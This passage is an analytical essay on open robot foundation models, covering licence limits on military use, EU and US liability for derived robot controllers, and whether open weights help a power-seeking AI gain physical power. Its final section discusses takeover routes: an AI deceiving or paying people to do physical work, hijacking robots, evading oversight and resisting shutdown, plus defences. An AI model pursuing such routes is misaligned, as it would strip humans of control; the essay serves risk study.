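Meta responded that any use of its models by the Chinese military was unauthorised and broke its policy. But the researchers already had the weights, and Meta had no technical way to take them back. It could have sued in California, but a judgment there would have been hard to enforce against a military institute in China.

Three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that it was making Llama available to US government agencies working on defence and national security, and to contractors including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. In May 2025, Meta and Anduril announced that they would develop headsets for soldiers together. In September 2025, Meta extended access to NATO, EU institutions and several allied governments in Europe and Asia.

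The public Llama 2 policy still bans military use, so in practice Meta decides which armed forces the ban applies to. An American company that retrained Llama to control military vehicles might therefore have Meta's permission.

Chinese military developers have since had less reason to use Llama. In October 2025, Reuters reported from patents, research papers and purchasing records that Chinese military organisations and their suppliers were working with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. One example was a military support vehicle from the state-owned arms maker Norinco. DeepSeek had released its best-known model, R1, under the MIT licence, so these developers could use it without breaking its terms.

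### Whether the restrictions make a difference

Restrictions have the most effect on companies with customers, investors and lawyers. The *Llama 2 Community License Guide* from SK Telecom, a large South Korean phone company, explains each obligation, including which names a derived model may have. The forum user who wanted GR00T for industrial robots asked before deploying it. *GR00T-N1.7 Unitree-G1*, a third-party robot model, is distributed under NVIDIA's licence, which users must accept before downloading. These few examples show that some builders read the terms, though people who ignore licences leave less evidence.

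A written ban also lets the developer act without proving that anyone was hurt. If Meta learned that a company was selling an armed robot built on OpenVLA, it could end the licence and ask a court to stop the sales. Meta's published permissions for particular governments would make it harder for the company to claim that it had misunderstood the ban. But Meta might struggle to prove a financial loss, because it gives its language model away. Liability law would determine whether a breach also helped an injured person's claim.

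One argument against relying on licences is that breaches are hard to detect. A robot's movements don't reveal which backbone produced them, and a private user or an armed force has no reason to publish the information, so in practice the licences bind only people who intend to comply. ChatBIT came to light because its developers had described it in a research paper.

A bigger problem for restrictive licences is that robot builders can switch models. A builder who dislikes Meta's terms can use another backbone, because the backbones of robot models are largely interchangeable and several are under Apache 2.0. The builder doesn't have to repeat OpenVLA's training on the new backbone either, because Xiaomi and Runway have already published trained robot models. Similarly, the backbone of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 uses the architecture of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, so a builder who wants to avoid NVIDIA's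 conditions can start from Qwen3-VL instead.

Developers also have a commercial reason to remove restrictions, as NVIDIA did with GR00T, because the limits that deter a careful company also stop it from building a product. A developer that kept a strict policy while its competitors moved to Apache 2.0 would probably lose law-abiding users and have little effect on those who ignore licences.

On balance, licences can influence how established companies use open robot models, but they do little to prevent deliberate misuse. Weights already published under an irrevocable licence would stay available even if every developer adopted Meta's policy.

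## Who is legally responsible for a derived robot controller

A licence binds the people who accept it, so it does little for someone injured by a robot. An injured person's claim depends mainly on product liability law, which the EU has recently rewritten to cover software.

In a hypothetical case, company A publishes the parameters of a language model for anyone to download. University B trains the model on robot recordings and publishes the result free of charge. Firm C fine-tunes B's model on 100 demonstrations, installs it in an arm and sells the robot to a warehouse in Germany in February 2027. The arm swings the wrong way and breaks a worker's wrist. Nobody can tell whether A's, B's or C's training caused the movement.

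### The firm that sold the robot

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive (European Parliament and Council of the EU, *Directive on liability for defective products*, 2024), a manufacturer must compensate a person injured by its defective product even if the manufacturer took every care. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect.

C's position is the clearest. Software counts as a product, and a manufacturer is liable for defective components that it builds in. The directive's preamble covers almost exactly this case. If a manufacturer builds in free software supplied non-commercially, the injured person can claim from the manufacturer but not from the software's developer. C therefore cannot avoid paying by blaming A or B. It also cannot limit the worker's rights by contract or make a dangerous robot safe by putting a warning in the manual.

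Under the directive, the worker can claim for her injury, but the warehouse cannot claim for broken stock because the directive excludes property used only for professional purposes. In Germany, statutory accident insurance would normally pay the worker first and largely replace a claim against her employer. The insurer could then claim from C, because the directive also lets those who take over an injured person's rights claim compensation.

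C's best defence may be that scientific knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. This is judged by the most advanced knowledge available, not by what C knew. Published trials already show fine-tuned robot models failing often, and one pressed down into objects until the robot stopped, so C could hardly claim that nobody knew of the general problem. But according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), the defence concerns the particular product and defect, so C could argue that no testing would have revealed this movement in this warehouse. Germany allows the defence for robots, but Finland excludes it.

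### Proving that the robot was defective

The worker has to prove her injury, the defect and the link between them. With a neural network of several billion parameters, proving a defect could be impossible without help, so the directive has courts presume one in several situations:

- C fails to disclose relevant evidence after a court orders it to.
- The robot breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury.
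- The injury came from an obvious malfunction during ordinary use.
- Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the worker shows that a defect is likely.

The last presumption can also cover the causal link, and the preamble gives machine learning as an example of complexity. The worker would not have to explain how the model works or why that makes her case hard to prove. C can try to rebut any of these presumptions, for instance by using the robot's records to show that someone had pushed the arm.

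C may not have the most useful evidence, such as A's training data, and the directive requires only parties to the case to disclose what they have. German courts can also order disclosure from third parties, including software suppliers, as A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains. An expert procedure lets a court examine source code or training data without immediately showing it to the other side. But a supplier can refuse to reveal its trade secrets, and its refusal does not create a presumption against C. Such an order would probably be even harder to enforce against a company outside the EU.

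### The developers upstream

The worker may also be able to claim from A or B if they supplied their models "in the course of a commercial activity". The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside such an activity.

B is probably exempt. According to the preamble, supply by a non-profit organisation is in principle not commercial, and neither is putting software in an open repository. B could lose the exemption if it charged C for the model.

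A's position is less certain, and courts have not yet settled it. A charges nothing, but a free release can attract customers to its paid services, and the directive treats some free supply as commercial, such as products given away in a sponsorship campaign. However, the preamble's examples of commercial open-source supply involve a price or the use of personal data, and A asks for neither.

A manufacturer is not liable for software if it proves that it supplied the software outside any commercial activity, because such software has not been "placed on the market". This rule applies whatever the licence, so it matters less that Meta's Llama terms ban some uses and that Llama may therefore not qualify as free and open-source software.

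If A did supply the model commercially, it could still argue that the defect arose later or came from C's design of the robot. The fact that a robot hit someone does not obviously make the text model it was built on defective. The worker would have a stronger argument against a developer that promoted its model for robots, as Alibaba did with Qwen3-VL, because courts must consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use.

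Timing also protects the developers of older models. The 1985 directive still governs products placed on the market before the new rules apply, and lawyers long disputed whether it covered software. If A published its model in 2023, when Llama 2 was released, a claim against A would probably come under the old rules, even though the claim against C comes under the new ones. It is unclear whether each download counts as a new supply. DLA Piper's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) predicts that the two regimes will run side by side for about ten years.

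If A and B are not liable, C bears the whole cost. The directive lets a company that has paid compensation recover money only from others liable under it, and open-source licences usually disclaim any warranty. C could buy insurance, or pay for a model from a supplier that agrees to share the risk.

The worker could still sue A or B for negligence under national law, but she would have to prove that they were careless. The European Commission proposed rules in 2022 to make such claims easier when AI causes harm, then withdrew the proposal in 2025.

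### When the buyer retrains the robot

Suppose the warehouse later records 50 of its own demonstrations and retrains the robot to lift heavier boxes. Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and puts it into service counts as a manufacturer.

The EU's Machinery Regulation defines a substantial modification as a physical or digital change that the original maker did not foresee and that creates a hazard or increases a risk enough to require certain new protective measures, such as guards that call for changes to the safety control system. If the robot's maker advertises that customers can teach it new tasks, the maker has foreseen the retraining and probably remains responsible. If the maker forbids retraining, a warehouse that retrains the robot anyway may legally become its manufacturer.

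A modifier is not liable if it proves that the damage relates to a part of the product that its modification did not affect. This defence is hard to apply to neural networks. If the warehouse used LoRA, it could argue that the fault lies in the original parameters, which LoRA leaves unchanged, but there may be no unaffected part because the robot's movements depend on those parameters and the adjustment together.

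Retraining can also change which law applies. According to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a substantial modification or update may bring an older product under the revised directive.

### Uneven adoption across the EU

The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states had to pass by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), written less than four months before the deadline, counted only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Eversheds Sutherland did not count Lithuania, but Reed Smith's count is more convincing because it gives the date and number of the Lithuanian act. Germany published its law on 27 October, bringing the total to at least four of 27 member states. Ireland had not published even a draft by early December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

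Sources also give slightly different starting dates. According to Reed Smith, a correction to the text changed the rules to cover products placed on the market after 8 December instead of after 9 December.

A worker injured in a country that had not yet implemented the directive could not rely on it against C, because a directive does not by itself create duties between private parties. Courts would have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allowed. The worker might also be able to claim compensation from the state for its delay.

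National laws may differ even though the directive is meant to set one standard. Finland and Sweden propose to drop the word "excessive" from the test of how difficult proof must be, which would help claimants. Reed Smith thinks courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this.

### Safety duties before the sale

Two other EU laws set duties that apply before anyone is hurt. The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, so C's robot must comply with it. C must assess the robot's risks, including foreseeable hazards from its autonomy. If the robot fails a safety requirement meant to prevent the worker's injury, a court will presume it was defective.

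The AI Act, which came into force in 2024, was due to add its own requirements for "high-risk" AI in machines. According to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), published by EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus took machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime in July 2026. The Commission must now write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. A robot sold in February 2027 therefore has to meet the machinery rules but not the AI Act's high-risk requirements.

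Those requirements may not cover the part of the robot that caused the injury, because they apply to AI that serves as a safety component, such as a system that detects people and stops the arm. The preamble to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) limits safety functions to systems whose provider intends them to prevent or reduce risks, which excludes systems intended solely for automation. C would describe its model as automating picking. The narrower reading favours C, because the AI Act's original definition also covered components whose malfunction endangers people, and a robot's controller easily fits that description. The robot as a whole must still meet the machinery safety requirements.

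Stricter checks under the Machinery Regulation depend partly on whether a safety system has "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes*, from the trade body IoT M2M Council, presents this as the deciding criterion in the new arrangement. A robot that keeps learning after the sale fits the description, but whether one with fixed parameters does is debatable.

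The change also weakened the AI Act's supply-chain duties. Under Article 25, a firm that gives an AI system a new high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties, and its component suppliers must agree in writing to provide the information it needs. Publishers of open-source tools are exempt from that agreement unless the tool is a general-purpose model. According to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), only a handful of articles now apply to high-risk AI in machinery, and Article 25 is not among them. An unofficial guide, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, also omits it from the list of requirements that the Commission must transfer. C may therefore have to show that its robot is safe without any right to information from A.

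The Product Liability Directive has no military exemption like the AI Act's, so the maker of a defective military robot could still owe compensation to an injured civilian.

### When a modifier becomes a model provider

The AI Act also puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, such as publishing a summary of their training data. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission said that someone who modifies such a model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

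For OpenVLA, the one-third threshold is 61,440 GPU-hours, because Meta's Llama 2 paper gives 184,320 for training the 7-billion-parameter model. OpenVLA's robot training took about 21,500 GPU-hours, or 12% of the original. Both teams used A100 processors, so GPU-hours are a reasonable stand-in for computation. On these figures, university B would not become a provider, and firm C's 10 to 15 hours of fine-tuning would make no difference.

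This is only an illustration, because Llama 2 came out before the AI Act. It might not even count as a general-purpose model under the guidelines, which use 10²³ operations as a rough minimum. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per parameter per token. Llama 2 learned from 2 trillion tokens, which gives:

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²²

At the same efficiency, a model that just reached the minimum would have taken about 219,000 GPU-hours to train, a third of which is 73,000. A robot team would therefore need more than three times OpenVLA's computing to become a provider, whichever general-purpose model it started from. The largest robot projects of 2026 might use that much, but even then, a model that outputs only movements may no longer count as general-purpose.

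### The United States

American product liability is mostly state law. In most states, a commercial seller is strictly liable for a defective product, but an injured person who claims the design was defective often has to show that a safer one was feasible. For C's robot, the safer design might limit the arm's force or add a separate sensor that stops it near people. The worker would not need to show how the neural network itself could have been better.

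The supplier of a sound component is generally not liable for a dangerous product that someone else builds with it, unless the supplier took a substantial part in integrating the component into the product.

| Party | EU, under the new directive | United States |
|---|---|---|
| A, the language model's developer | Liable if it supplied the model commercially and the model was defective | Liable if the model counts as a product and was defective, or if A substantially helped to integrate it |
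| B, the university | Probably outside the directive | Probably not a commercial seller, but open to a negligence claim |
| C, the robot's seller | Liable without fault | Strictly liable in most states, with more to prove about design |
| The warehouse, as employer | Depends on national law, unless it substantially modified the robot | Usually workers' compensation instead of a lawsuit |

American courts still disagree about whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager who died after using a chatbot, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims in May 2025 as far as they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. She also let claims proceed against Google, partly on the theory that it had supplied a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. A robot's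 movements express no ideas, so a robot maker would find it harder than a chatbot company to argue that its software is speech.

In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products under federal law. A company that deployed a system and substantially modified it could become liable as its developer, much as in the EU. The bill would settle whether C's software is a product, but courts would still have to decide how far back in the chain a defect originated.

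No court in the EU or the United States appears to have ruled on an injury caused by a robot that runs on a foundation model. The nearest cases concern cars. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned Tesla 33% of the fault for a fatal crash in which a driver was using its Autopilot software, and assigned the driver the rest. This cut Tesla's share of the compensatory damages to a third, although the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer's liability to an injured person does not shrink because someone else also contributed to the harm. C would still owe the worker full compensation for a defective robot even if a warehouse operator had carelessly sent the arm towards her.

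## Whether open robot models give a hostile AI physical power

Courts can hold only people and companies responsible for a robot. Some researchers worry that an AI system could seek power against the wishes of its builders, a harm that liability law would do little to prevent. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) describes one version of this scenario in detail. In it, people build systems that plan strategically and outperform the best humans at tasks such as research, engineering and persuasion. Some of these systems have goals their makers did not intend, and seek power to achieve them. People deploy them anyway, because they are useful and behaved well in tests. In the final step, as *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) summarises it, the power-seeking grows until humanity is permanently disempowered.

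The physical bottleneck argument challenges that final step. An AI needs people to make its chips, generate its electricity and repair its cooling equipment, so it would soon stop working if it killed them or lost their cooperation. Free robot models might matter because robots are the obvious replacement for those workers.

### The people an AI would still need

In 2025, researchers at RAND, a US policy research organisation, studied whether an AI could cause human extinction if it tried. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they found it very hard but not impossible. The AI would need four things: the goal of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing, and the ability to carry on without people. It would need the last because it would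 still have to act against survivors after society had begun to collapse.

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) proposes as a milestone an AI population that could survive and grow indefinitely without humans, which is close to RAND's fourth requirement. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, debated the idea with the journalist Timothy B. Lee (Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*). She guessed that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems, and Lee agreed.

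Lee argues that AI would depend on people for a long time because the work is so varied. Somebody has to mine ore, climb telephone poles and crawl through narrow spaces to connect cables. These jobs are spread around the world, so a mine in Chile needs a person in Chile even if machines do 99% of the work there. Lee also thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on those tasks because they are profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error.

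Some people who think AI could kill everyone accept that it would need machines first. According to *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, robots would have to build more robots until the system was about as large as the world economy, and chip factories would be the hardest part. Construction on that scale would be difficult to hide.

An AI's dependence on people also gives them a chance to intervene. Carlsmith describes limiting a system by controlling its circumstances, just as an employer might not give a contractor access to the company's bank account. An AI that needs people to supply its electricity is limited in a similar way. But Carlsmith warns that such controls have to keep pace with the system's abilities, since a contractor who is good enough at hacking can get into the account anyway.

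### Paying, persuading or deceiving people

*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory's reply to RAND, argues that an AI could gain control first, make people do the physical work, and take as long as it liked after that. On this view, an AI's need for people to keep machines running is a real bottleneck but does not prevent a loss of control, because those people could work under the AI's orders.

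An AI might not need to win these people over. Power station workers do not approve each customer, and an AI with money could buy electricity and repairs as companies do. It would have to deceive people mainly about who was paying and why.

Cotra and Lee discuss a more organised version, in which people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them what to do. Lee thinks this could become technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, but he doubts people would put up with it. Cotra suggested a thousand unskilled workers might be enough, while Lee thinks it would take tens of millions. The number matters because an AI could coerce or recruit a few hundred people far more easily than a whole industry, and the secret would be easier to keep.

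None of this requires a robot, so open robot models affect it only by reducing the number of people an AI would need.

### Taking over existing machines

In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that the millions of robots already in use, including autonomous cars, drones and household machines, could be "a software update away" from serving an attacker. The attacker might be a hostile government or an AI acting on its own. For example, vehicles could block roads while drones damaged infrastructure.

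This is a serious argument about sabotage, but sabotage does not remove the bottleneck. A hijacked car can block a port, but it cannot repair a transformer or run a chip factory. An AI that attacked infrastructure this way would also damage the supply chains it depended on. Replacing human maintenance workers would require robots with mobility and good hands, and few such robots exist.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which participants acted as senior US security officials responding to a crisis. According to RAND, the AI in the scenario controlled robots, drones, and water and power systems. The exercise assumed this control in order to study the government's response, so it is not evidence that an AI could gain such control.

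Current AI systems do not appear able to cause humanity to lose control, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, as cited in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). They would have to get much better at gaining access to real-world systems, planning over long periods, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. Axios adds that some AI agents have recently acted autonomously and maliciously, so this finding could become outdated.

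### Waiting until robots are common

An AI could also wait for people to build the robots. Carlsmith compares advanced AI to chimpanzees that scientists have made smarter than humans. The chimps would seize power if they could, but they can also design vaccines and win elections for whoever uses them. He expects somebody would give them influence in the outside world, even knowing the risk. Similarly, companies might connect AI to millions of robots for ordinary commercial reasons.

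Researchers disagree about how soon that could happen. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought describe an "industrial explosion" in three phases. First, AI directs human workers. Then robots and factories produce more robots and factories without human labour. Finally, new technology allows manufacturing with atomic precision. They discuss a case for physical output eventually doubling every week.

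Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, makes a more conservative calculation. He assumes that AI can do all human cognitive work, and can therefore control robots, but that no other technology improves. He uses US government tables showing what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Today people consume about four-fifths of output, partly because extra factories would have no workers. If robots could staff them, the economy could reinvest far more, and Binder finds that output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years if construction delays are included.

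Starting from today's economy would be slower. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, while robot production would rise from near zero to tens of millions of units within a few years. Binder also calculates that, ignoring repairs and mistakes, a $30,000 robot replacing a worker paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks of continuous work.

One reader of *The Industrial Explosion*, an essay on the same idea, objected that it ignored Amdahl's law, which limits the gain from speeding up only part of a process. If people still have to do a share *s* of the work, the same workforce can support at most 1/*s* times as much output. Binder accepts the limit but thinks it allows a lot of growth. If people had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, and he expects AI to have learned the remaining tasks by then.

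The main disagreement is over whether robots are limited more by their bodies or by their control. Binder points to control, noting that people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s and that amputees have farmed and welded with simple hooks. Cotra also suspects that control is the larger problem. Lee stresses touch, energy use and repair, noting that a robot's elbow motor cannot heal as a human finger does.

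RoboColosseum offers some evidence for Binder and Cotra's view. Operators could steer the G1 humanoid through household tasks that the fine-tuned models always failed, so those failures came from the models' control rather than the robot's body. The demonstrations hardly test durability, so they do not settle Lee's point about it.

The forecasts are hard to compare because they assume different things.

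| Source | Forecast | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| ABI Research, cited by Vermeer and colleagues | Shipments of mobile robots reach 2.8 million by 2030 | Growth in commercial uses; most of these machines are not humanoids |
| Lee | 100 million to a billion humanoids 10 to 20 years after a good prototype | Nobody has built that prototype yet |
| Cotra | Self-sufficient AI more likely than not within 10 years | Large gains in AI and parallel automation of physical work |
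| Binder | Robot production of tens of millions within a few years | AI can already do human cognitive work |

Lee's median estimate is that AI will become self-sufficient in 50 years, with a 10 to 20% chance that it never does. He bases this partly on Starship's delivery robots, which seemed ready to spread everywhere when he saw them six years earlier. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere.

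As Cotra understands it, manufacturers make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids a year. If they made 10,000 this year and doubled production annually, they would have made about 10 million after 10 years and 100 million after a little over 13. If each robot wore out after a week instead of a year, keeping the same number working would require 52 times the production, or almost six more doublings. The repair problem that concerns Lee could therefore delay reaching a given number of working robots by several years, even if production grew very fast.

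Production without people on site already exists in one narrow form. Robots at a FANUC plant in Japan have assembled other robots around the clock since 2001, according to IMD's *Beyond chatbots* (2025). But this is a fixed process that people designed, and it depends on outside suppliers.

A reader of Understanding AI, Lee's publication, suggested preserving the bottleneck by banning humanoid robots, so that computers would still need people to maintain them. Binder doubts that such a ban would last, because any country that allowed the robots would become far richer than those that did not. Waiting for robots is also risky for a hostile AI, because its developers may detect its intentions, retrain it or replace it with a newer model.

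### Ten steps in a row

Replacing a maintenance worker requires a robot to complete long jobs, so the success rate of a single task gives a misleading impression. Suppose a job has *n* steps, the robot succeeds at each with probability *p*, and it can retry a failed step once. If a share *c* of failures leave the objects in a state where a retry is possible, the chance of finishing the whole job is:

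P = [p + c(1 − p)p]ⁿ

With no retries, *c* is 0 and the formula becomes *p*ⁿ. The table shows the chance of finishing a ten-step job. The first three rates come from RoboColosseum: the ceiling on new tasks, and π0.5's results after fine-tuning on the Franka and on the two-armed YAM. These rates are for whole tasks, which the table treats as steps in a longer job.

| Success per step | No retries | One retry, half of failures can be retried | One retry, all failures can be retried |
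|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 1 in 725 million | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 1.4 million |
| 84% | 17% | 38% | 77% |
| 93.6% | 52% | 71% | 96% |
| 99% | 90% | 95% | 99.9% |

Retries help a lot when a mistake does no damage, as when a gripper closes on air, but not when the robot drops a glass or snaps a connector. The robot also has to detect that it has failed, and the vision-language models that Guru and colleagues tested often got this wrong.

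The calculation assumes that failures are independent, but real failures tend to cluster. A robot might complete every step in 84% of rooms and none in the rest. It would then finish the job 84% of the time, and retries would make no difference.

A person who fixes each failed step would help a robot more than any retry rule. Suppose each attempt takes 30 seconds and the person needs a minute to fix a failed step. At an 84% success rate per step without retries, a ten-step job needs 1.6 interventions on average, so one person could look after about four robots. If each robot can retry every failed step once, one person could look after about 23. At a 13% success rate, the person would do most of the work.

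For an AI that wanted to replace people, reliability mostly determines how many people it would still need. At 84% with one retry, a million robots would keep about 42,000 supervisors busy at any moment, not counting anyone who repairs the robots. That is far fewer than a million workers, and well within Binder's allowance of one task in 20. But the 84% applies to tasks that people have demonstrated at the same site. Maintaining power lines and chip factories constantly raises new problems, for which the 13% ceiling is currently the better guide. A robot working alone through 1,000 steps would need a success rate of about 99.99% per step to have a 90% chance of finishing without a failure.

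### What publishing the weights changes

Open robot models make control software free and permanently available, let it run where no provider can see the requests or cut off the user, and speed up research.

The loss of oversight matters most for a hijacked or secretly operated robot. Vermeer and colleagues suggest that a robot without enough computing power to run a large AI model would be less useful to an attacker. Small open models weaken this protection because a large model on a distant server could decide what to do and send short instructions, which a small policy on the robot would turn into movements. NaVILA already divides the work this way for a walking robot. RAND proposes that robots accept wireless signals only from authorised sources.

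Vermeer and colleagues propose barring AI with general human-level ability from building or downloading robot controllers unless a person authorises and supervises it. The company running the AI would have to enforce this, since websites that host open models let anyone download them. The rule would not stop an AI that had escaped its developer's control.

The effect of open models on research speed may be more important than any of this, but it is also the hardest to measure, and nobody has worked out how much of the recent progress depended on open weights. If open models bring reliable robots forward by several years, they shorten the period in which an AI still needs people, but they also bring the benefits of those robots sooner.

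Open models also increase the number of people who can connect AI to machines. Carlsmith argues that as more groups gain access to powerful AI agents, the chance grows that at least one is careless, overconfident or indifferent to the risk. The same reasoning applies to robots. Early accidents seem more likely to come from a hobbyist or small company that gives a frontier agent unrestricted control of a robot arm than from an AI that downloads a controller for itself.

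Open weights do not supply arms, motors, factories or spare parts. They also do not make the policy reliable, so an AI with a copy of π0.5 would have the same failure rates as any other user.

### Whether a capable AI would need open models

An AI able to threaten human control could probably operate robots without open VLAs. In RoboColosseum, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 got further on new tasks than the open VLAs did, despite having no robot training. A capable AI could also steal a closed model, or train its own on public recordings, as OpenVLA was. If it hijacked a robot, that robot would already have a working controller.

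Binder's assumptions lead to the same conclusion. If an AI can do every remote job, including real-time control, it can learn to operate a robot, and downloading a policy saves it only some time and computing.

The opposing argument is that open robot models could help a less capable AI. For a time, AI systems may be able to plan and deceive well but be too slow to move a robot smoothly, and a free, fast controller would then be an advantage. The language models in Berman and colleagues' simulations, for example, were slow and did far better when they could call on a VLA. It is unclear how long this period might last, and RoboColosseum's results suggest that it may already be ending for slow tabletop tasks.

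Releasing robot models openly seems to make little difference to an AI capable enough to run an economy, and somewhat more to weaker systems and the people who misuse them. The supply and reliability of robots constrain both groups much more than access to the models does.

### How open models help defenders

Outside researchers can test an open model without the developer's permission. They can already check, for example, whether a robot running π0.5 will follow a harmful instruction or whether someone can hijack it with a misleading picture.

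Running its model locally can also make a robot harder to take over. A robot that relies on an API has to accept commands over a network, but one with a local model can follow RAND's proposed rule against wireless reception. An attacker who broke into an API provider's servers could command every customer's robot at once, and Vermeer and colleagues worry about this kind of shared weakness.

But open models can create a shared weakness too. If thousands of robots run the same published policy, an attacker can study it privately and look for inputs that make all of them misbehave. The developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it, whereas a closed provider can quickly fix every customer's robot. Which design is safer depends on how well the closed provider protects its servers and how often owners of robots running open models update them, and there is little evidence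 about either.

### What evidence would change the assessment

Cotra wants someone to map every stage of AI production, from mines to power stations, and count the people each one needs. She would then track how quickly the total falls. A fall from tens of millions to thousands would greatly weaken the bottleneck argument, while a total that stayed flat through several years of progress in robotics would support it. She would also watch the quality of robotic hands and how fast factories make humanoid robots.

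Lee would change his mind if humanoids became cheap, numerous and easy to repair sooner than he expects, even if their hands stayed clumsy, because people could redesign machines with bigger knobs that they could turn. If robotics advanced quickly but companies still bought specialised robots and hired people to fill the gaps, he would take that as a sign that human workers remained essential.

A fairly simple experiment could test whether openness itself matters. Researchers could give the same frontier agent a series of long maintenance jobs in unfamiliar buildings, first alone, then with an open VLA as a tool, and then with a closed one, and record how often a person had to step in. If the open VLA greatly reduced interventions, publishing such models would give AI agents a physical ability they otherwise lack. If the agent did as well alone, releasing the weights would matter much less.

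The value of a provider's oversight also needs testing. Companies that sell access to robot models could report how many dangerous requests they detect and how many they miss. If they catch very few, running a model outside their oversight removes little protection.
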